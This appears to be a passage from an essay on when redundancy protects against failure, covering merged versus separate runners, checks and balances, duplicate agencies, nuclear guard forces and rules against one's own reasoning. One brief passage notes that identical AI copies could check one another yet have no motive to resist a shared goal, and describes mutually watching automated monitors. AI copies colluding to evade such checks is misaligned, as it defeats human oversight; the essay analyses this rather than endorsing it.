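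Counting runners gives the wrong answer when they can be joined in new ways. A merged runner is rejected because he counts as one, while two runners roped together at the ankle are accepted because they count as two, even though a failure in either stops both. If each runner has three parts that each fail on 10% of runs, the roped pair arrives 53% of the time, compared with 73% for a single runner.

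Yudkowsky distinguishes between carrying out an adaptation and recomputing what it was for, to explain how a habit can outlast its usefulness. An adaptation is an inherited trait that spread because it helped earlier generations reproduce. For example, people follow an inherited taste for certain foods rather than calculating how many calories and nutrients they need before a meal. He sums this up in a phrase from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, that organisms are "adaptation-executers rather than fitness-maximizers". Someone who recomputes the messenger rule, instead of carrying it out by counting runners, asks which parts would have to fail before the message was lost and finds that the merged runner passes.

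Yudkowsky makes this argument about the human sense of fairness, but he says only that the messenger rule "may even be instinctive". If people do have an instinct against trusting single agents, it can't be very broad. People routinely trust their lives to a single aircraft because it has spares inside it. *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), by the political scientist Martin Landau, opens with an emergency landing he had lived through, in which the rudder was impaired and the pilot compensated with other features of the aircraft. An instinct might still apply only to people, and mislead us about AIs because we picture them as people. This is closer to what Yudkowsky suggests, but it's harder to test.

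A rule may make people safer whatever its origin, even if they follow it blindly, so we have to ask what each rule protects against and whether merging agents removes that danger.

### Messengers, bridges and baskets

The rule against sending one messenger mainly protects against a runner's collapse, and merging protects against this better than a second runner does. But a second runner also lets the town compare two messages. If the runners never garble a message in the same way, a town that receives both copies will notice any mistake. A merged runner delivers one copy, so the town gets no warning unless he reports that his two memories disagree. With separate runners, the town can compare copies only if both arrive, which happens on only 53% of runs for the runners above.

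Engineers' warnings about single points of failure concern parts, and people misapply them when they count whole agents instead. *Optimum number of single points of failure* compares a chain, which drops its load if any link breaks, with a rope of eight strands, which still has seven if one breaks. A lone runner is like a chain of N links. A merged pair has no such links except whatever joins the two bodies, so being one agent doesn't make it a single point of failure. It can still be one for wrong actions if one faulty decision controls the whole body.

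The same essay argues that the best number of single points of failure is rarely zero. Thicker struts, for example, make a bridge heavier, and beyond some point the extra weight makes a collapse more likely. The essay recommends estimating how likely each part is to fail, how bad the result would be, and how much each additional dollar would help, then moving money between parts until no further move reduces the expected damage. By this method, a merged runner with a weak joint should spend money on the joint before buying a third heart.

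The advice not to put all your eggs in one basket is about how much one accident can destroy. Suppose someone drops one basket in ten. He can expect to keep 90% of his eggs whether he carries them in one basket or divides them equally between two. He loses everything 10% of the time with one basket and 1% of the time with two, but with two he loses at least half the eggs 19% of the time. Two baskets are better if half the eggs would be enough, and one is better if he needs them all.

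Merging makes a single agent much less likely to fail. If two separate runners each carry half of a merchant's gold, all of it arrives on 53% of runs and none on 7%. A merged runner carrying all the gold delivers everything on 97% of runs and nothing on 3%, so the merchant has no reason to divide it if the only risk is that a runner's parts fail. But merging doesn't protect against dangers on the road. A thief who stops the merged runner takes all the gold, however many hearts the runner has.

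### Checks and balances

Mark Waser appealed to both checks and balances and redundancy, but the two protect against different things. James Madison gave the classic defence of checks and balances in *Federalist 51* (1788), one of the essays urging Americans to ratify their Constitution. He wrote that a government would need no controls if angels governed. Because people govern, its designers must first give it power over the public and then "oblige it to control itself".

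Madison didn't expect written limits to be enough. In *Optimizing Constitutionalism*, Vermeule follows Madison's argument through three of the essays. Madison argued that elections and a formal division of powers won't contain a tyrannical legislature unless officials elsewhere in the government have personal reasons to resist it. He wanted to tie each official's interests to the rights of his office, so that ambition would counteract ambition.

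Madison feared wrong actions by officials who were fully capable of doing their jobs. A spare official would not prevent such actions, and merging the branches would make them more likely, because a merged government holds all the powers that he wanted to keep apart. But he didn't think that having more people in power made a government safe either. Big Think quotes him calling it tyranny when all powers are in the same hands, "whether of one, a few, or many". Madison and Yudkowsky therefore agree that counting agents is the wrong test. Madison's test is whether some part of the government has both the power and the motive to stop another part.

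Identical AIs might be able to check one another but have no motive to do so. Three copies could catch a change that only one of them had made, as in Waser's scenario, but they would have no reason to resist a plan that served a goal they all shared.

Peterson, Miller and Duettmann open *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* with Madison's passage about angels, then propose a defence against weapons made with advanced nanotechnology. Many automated monitors would watch one another as well as the outside world, and would act early against any monitor that malfunctioned. Their proposal requires secure computers, because otherwise the monitors might all run the same flawed software, and someone who could take over one could take over the rest.

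Checks can become weaker as they multiply. Law & Liberty's *Too Many Steps of Review?* observes that each institution reviewing a policy may wrongly expect another to read it carefully. Game theorists study a simple version of this problem, the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that each of n reviewers loses L if a bad policy gets through, that careful reading costs a reviewer c, which is less than L, and that one careful reader always finds the fault. A lone reviewer will always read. If there are several and all follow the same strategy, each reads just often enough that the others gain nothing by reading more or less. The chance that nobody reads is then

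(c/L)^(n/(n−1))

If the burden of reading is a tenth of the loss when nobody reads, the chance that nobody reads is 1% with two reviewers, 3.2% with three and 7.7% with ten. A single reviewer is better in this model, but only because the model assumes that he is honest and competent, and Madison was concerned with what happens when that assumption is false.

Vermeule suggests that limits on presidential power might provoke presidents to abuse it. He would rather weigh all the risks of government than guard strictly against one. Turley, who reviewed his book, is highly sceptical of this approach and points out that Vermeule himself calls the possibility of provoking abuse remote.

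### Duplicate agencies

Landau defended duplication in government partly on engineering grounds. He wrote that arithmetic increases in redundancy yield geometric increases in reliability, in a passage that appears in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022). The formulas for separate runners show the same pattern if failures are independent.

This is no reason to keep the agencies apart. Landau used the airliner as his model of reliability, and he also admired living organisms for finding and correcting their own errors. Both are single systems with built-in spares, so they are more like the merged runner than like a pair of rival departments.

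His other argument does need separate agencies. Landau, quoted at length in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), argues that a plan becomes an experiment once someone carries it out, and that nobody can judge an experiment without something to compare it with. He therefore wanted agencies to pursue competing strategies "both simultaneously and separately". An organisation with the fewest possible parts could not detect its own errors. A merged agency that followed one plan would have the same difficulty, even if every clerk had a backup.

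Acquisition Talk, a blog about military purchasing, gives the example of rocket launches, for which the US Defense Department was paying over $400 million each on average. The blog argues that nobody would have known a launch could cost less than $100 million if SpaceX, a separate company, hadn't built its own rocket. A spare production line at the existing supplier would have protected the department against breakdowns but wouldn't have shown that it was overpaying.

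Some duplication isn't intended as a precaution. Doran, in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy*, reports that the US government had 82 programmes to ensure teacher quality in 2011. He blames congressional committees with overlapping responsibilities, which create programmes to protect and extend their territory, and thinks redundancy arises "by accident rather than by design". Duplicate programmes help to detect errors only if someone compares their results.

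Doran favours a reform that would encourage Congress to consider several designs for a programme but discourage it from running several at once. This would save money and might catch mistakes at the design stage, but it would give up the comparison Landau wanted between plans already in effect.

### Two people for one dangerous act

People who handle nuclear weapons work under a two-man rule, which requires at least two people to be present wherever one person acting alone could cause a catastrophe. Russia's nuclear weapons guards require three people, according to *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004). The rule protects against wrong actions, whether deliberate or mistaken.

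Suppose the act goes ahead only if both people take part. If each would wrongly take part on 1% of occasions, independently of the other, both would do so on 0.01%. A merged agent that makes one decision and can perform both roles would wrongly act on 1% of occasions, so merging removes the protection. The agent could keep the protection by having two separate parts that must both approve. But neither part could then replace the other, and losing either would also block the act when it was justified.

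The second person has to judge independently. If he simply follows the first one time in ten, the rate of wrong actions rises about elevenfold, from 0.01% to 0.11%.

### When more guards mean less security

After 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make the sites less secure. Downer notes that Sagan had already found that false signals from safety devices and backup systems in the American missile-warning network had nearly triggered nuclear wars.

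Sagan described three ways extra guards could do harm: common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation. Common-mode error is also called common-cause failure. An example is a guard who works for the attackers and defeats the rest. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, which Sagan later wrote with Matthew Bunn, cites a database in which guards committed 41% of the insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. CISAC's *Insiders pose highest risk to nuclear security* reports their finding that insiders carried out or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known.

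If one guard in a hundred is a traitor, a force of five has a 4.9% chance of including at least one traitor, and a force of twenty has an 18.2% chance. Whether the larger force is worse depends on what a single traitor can do. If he can open a gate and let thieves in unseen, more guards mean more risk. If the attackers have to fight their way in, Bunn argues, the larger force is safer. With three attackers, a traitor could be disastrous in a force of five but would make little difference in a force of twenty. A larger force also has enough people to apply the two-man rule.

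Social shirking means that people take less care when they know others are doing the same job. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed, apparently because switches had been installed upside down, even though more than a hundred people had taken part in reviews of it. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that social shirking contributed to the crash.

Sagan illustrated shirking with a guard who is 75% effective alone, and assumed that each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn replied that the result depends heavily on this assumption, and tried multiplying everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 for each additional guard instead. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds.

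| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 84.0% | 86.9% | 91.7% |
| 3 | 83.4% | 90.4% | 96.6% |
| 4 | 76.0% | 91.5% | 98.4% |
| 5 | 55.6% | 91.7% | 99.1% |
| 6 | 0% | 91.2% | 99.5% |

Sagan's assumption implies that six guards would be useless, which is hard to believe because many sites employ more than six. Bunn also thought that guards might become braver as their numbers grew. Some guards at American plants had told interviewers that they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned.

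Merging should prevent shirking among parts that can't choose how hard to work, because a heart doesn't pump less well when it has a spare. It doesn't prevent overcompensation, the tendency to take more risks when one feels safer. Norman's example is that people drive faster when their cars have seat belts. A merged runner who trusts his spare heart may run harder, or his masters may send him over worse ground. If this raises the failure rate of each of his three parts from 10% to just under 16%, he is no more reliable than two separate runners who kept to their usual pace.

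Nobody has measured how strong these effects are at real nuclear sites. Bunn saw the mock attacks that American sites already stage with harmless weapons as a source of data, but defenders who know the date of a test are unlikely to shirk. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's mechanisms. Common-mode error could make extra guards harmful, and shirking made this worse, but overcompensation didn't cause the system to backfire. A simulation can show that Sagan's reasoning is consistent, but it can't measure the effects at real sites. In a panel discussion transcribed by CISAC (2017), Sagan said his exchange with Bunn had made them both realise how little good empirical work existed on insider threats.

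### When to trust the calculation

Someone who rejects a rule because of a calculation also takes the risk that the calculation is wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg examined this problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), using claims that a disaster at a particle accelerator is almost impossible. Let F be the failure and A the event that the argument behind the calculation is sound. Then

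P(F) = P(F | A) × P(A) + P(F | not A) × P(not A)

A calculation gives only P(F | A). If that probability is very small, nearly all the real risk may come from the chance that the argument is unsound because the theory is mistaken, the model omits something important, or the arithmetic contains an error.

The four merged runners with a hundred subsystems have a calculated failure rate of 0.06%, compared with 0.26% for a thousand separate runners. But if there is a 1% chance that some assumption about the merging is wrong, and the merged runner would then fail half the time, his overall chance of failure is 0.99 × 0.06% + 0.01 × 50%, or about 0.56%, which is worse than the thousand separate runners.

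This comparison treats the figure for the separate runners as certain, which is fair only if the doubtful assumption is specific to merging, such as an assumption about the strength of the joint. If both calculations had a 1% chance of being wrong with the same consequences, the thousand runners would fail about 0.76% of the time and the merged four would still fail less often. Doubt about the calculations is a reason to prefer the older arrangement of separate runners only to the extent that people understand it better.

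We can also work out how much doubt it takes to change the decision. Let a be the merged agent's calculated failure rate, b the failure rate of the separate agents, and f the merged agent's failure rate if the calculation is wrong. When f is greater than b, merging is better as long as the chance of error is below

(b − a) / (f − a)

The table uses f = 50% and again takes the separate runners' figures as correct.

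| Comparison | Merged fails | Separate fail | Chance of error that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies, 3 subsystems, p = 10% | 3.0% | 7.3% | 9.3% |
| Two copies, 3 subsystems, p = 1% | 0.03% | 0.09% | 0.12% |
| Merged four, thousand separate; 100 subsystems, p = 5% | 0.06% | 0.26% | 0.4% |
| Two copies, 100 subsystems, p = 5% | 22.1% | 98.8% | none |

In the last case, merging is better even if the calculation is certainly wrong, because a runner who fails half the time is still more reliable than a pair that nearly always fails. A rough calculation is therefore enough to justify breaking the rule. In the second and third cases, the calculation would have to be extraordinarily trustworthy to justify breaking it. Yudkowsky told Waser that outsiders' advice to a specialist fails at least 95% of the time. Even a 1% chance that an objection to the merged four is right would be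 more than enough to reverse the choice.

Aircraft engineers face the problem that units may fail together whenever they use redundancy to demonstrate safety. US regulators require safety-critical parts to fail no more than once in a billion hours, a rate too low to confirm in a laboratory. Downer explains that engineers instead test single units and multiply their failure rates. If each of two units fails one time in ten thousand, they calculate that both fail one time in a hundred million. But if there is a 1% chance that the units always fail together, the risk is about one in a million, a hundred times the calculated figure.

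Norman describes a pilot who decided that his three engines couldn't all be failing, because the chance was one in a million. Norman points out that there are about seven million flights a year, so a one-in-a-million event would happen on about seven of them.

The culture could test the merged runner before relying on him. To be 95% confident that he fails less often than two separate runners who lose 7.3% of their messages, it would need about 40 successful runs in a row. To show that the merged four is better than a thousand separate runners, it would need more than 1,100 successful runs in a row. Trials with unimportant messages would reveal bad joints and weak hearts, but not whether a runner could be bribed when the message is valuable.

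### Rules against one's own reasoning

Five years after his letter to Drexler, Yudkowsky argued in *Ethical Injunctions* (2008) that people should obey some rules even when their own calculations favor breaking them. They shouldn't rob banks, for example, even if they have concluded that the money would do more good elsewhere. Evolution has made humans good at finding noble reasons for doing what benefits them, and clever plans often go wrong in ways the planner never considered.

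The reasoning depends on how often the forbidden act is justified. Suppose robbing a bank is right in one situation in ten thousand, and people wrongly conclude it is right in one in a hundred of the other situations. Even if they recognise every real exception, only about 1% of those who conclude that they should rob a bank are correct, so they would do better to follow the rule. Now suppose merging is the better design in half of all cases, and engineers' calculations give the wrong answer 10% of the time. Engineers who conclude that they should merge are then right 90% of the time, and following a rule against merging would usually give them the worse design.

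The letter and the essay are therefore compatible, although one criticises people for clinging to a rule and the other for abandoning rules too easily. They differ mainly in which judgement they criticise. An engineer comparing two sets of spare parts usually has no personal stake in the answer, but a bank robber does. Anyone who expects to command the merged runner also has a stake, so their calculations deserve more suspicion.

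In an essay from the same month, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky limited this kind of rule to humans. He wrote that he wouldn't be alarmed if a well-designed AI judged it right to sacrifice one person to save five. But humans decide whether to build such an AI and whether to trust it alone, so they might still want a rule that requires a second, separate agent. If two runners each have three subsystems, and each subsystem fails on 10% of runs, following the rule means losing about four more messages in every hundred. That may be acceptable in exchange for protection against an unknown error. With a hundred subsystems that each fail on 5% of runs, it means losing about 77 more in every hundred.
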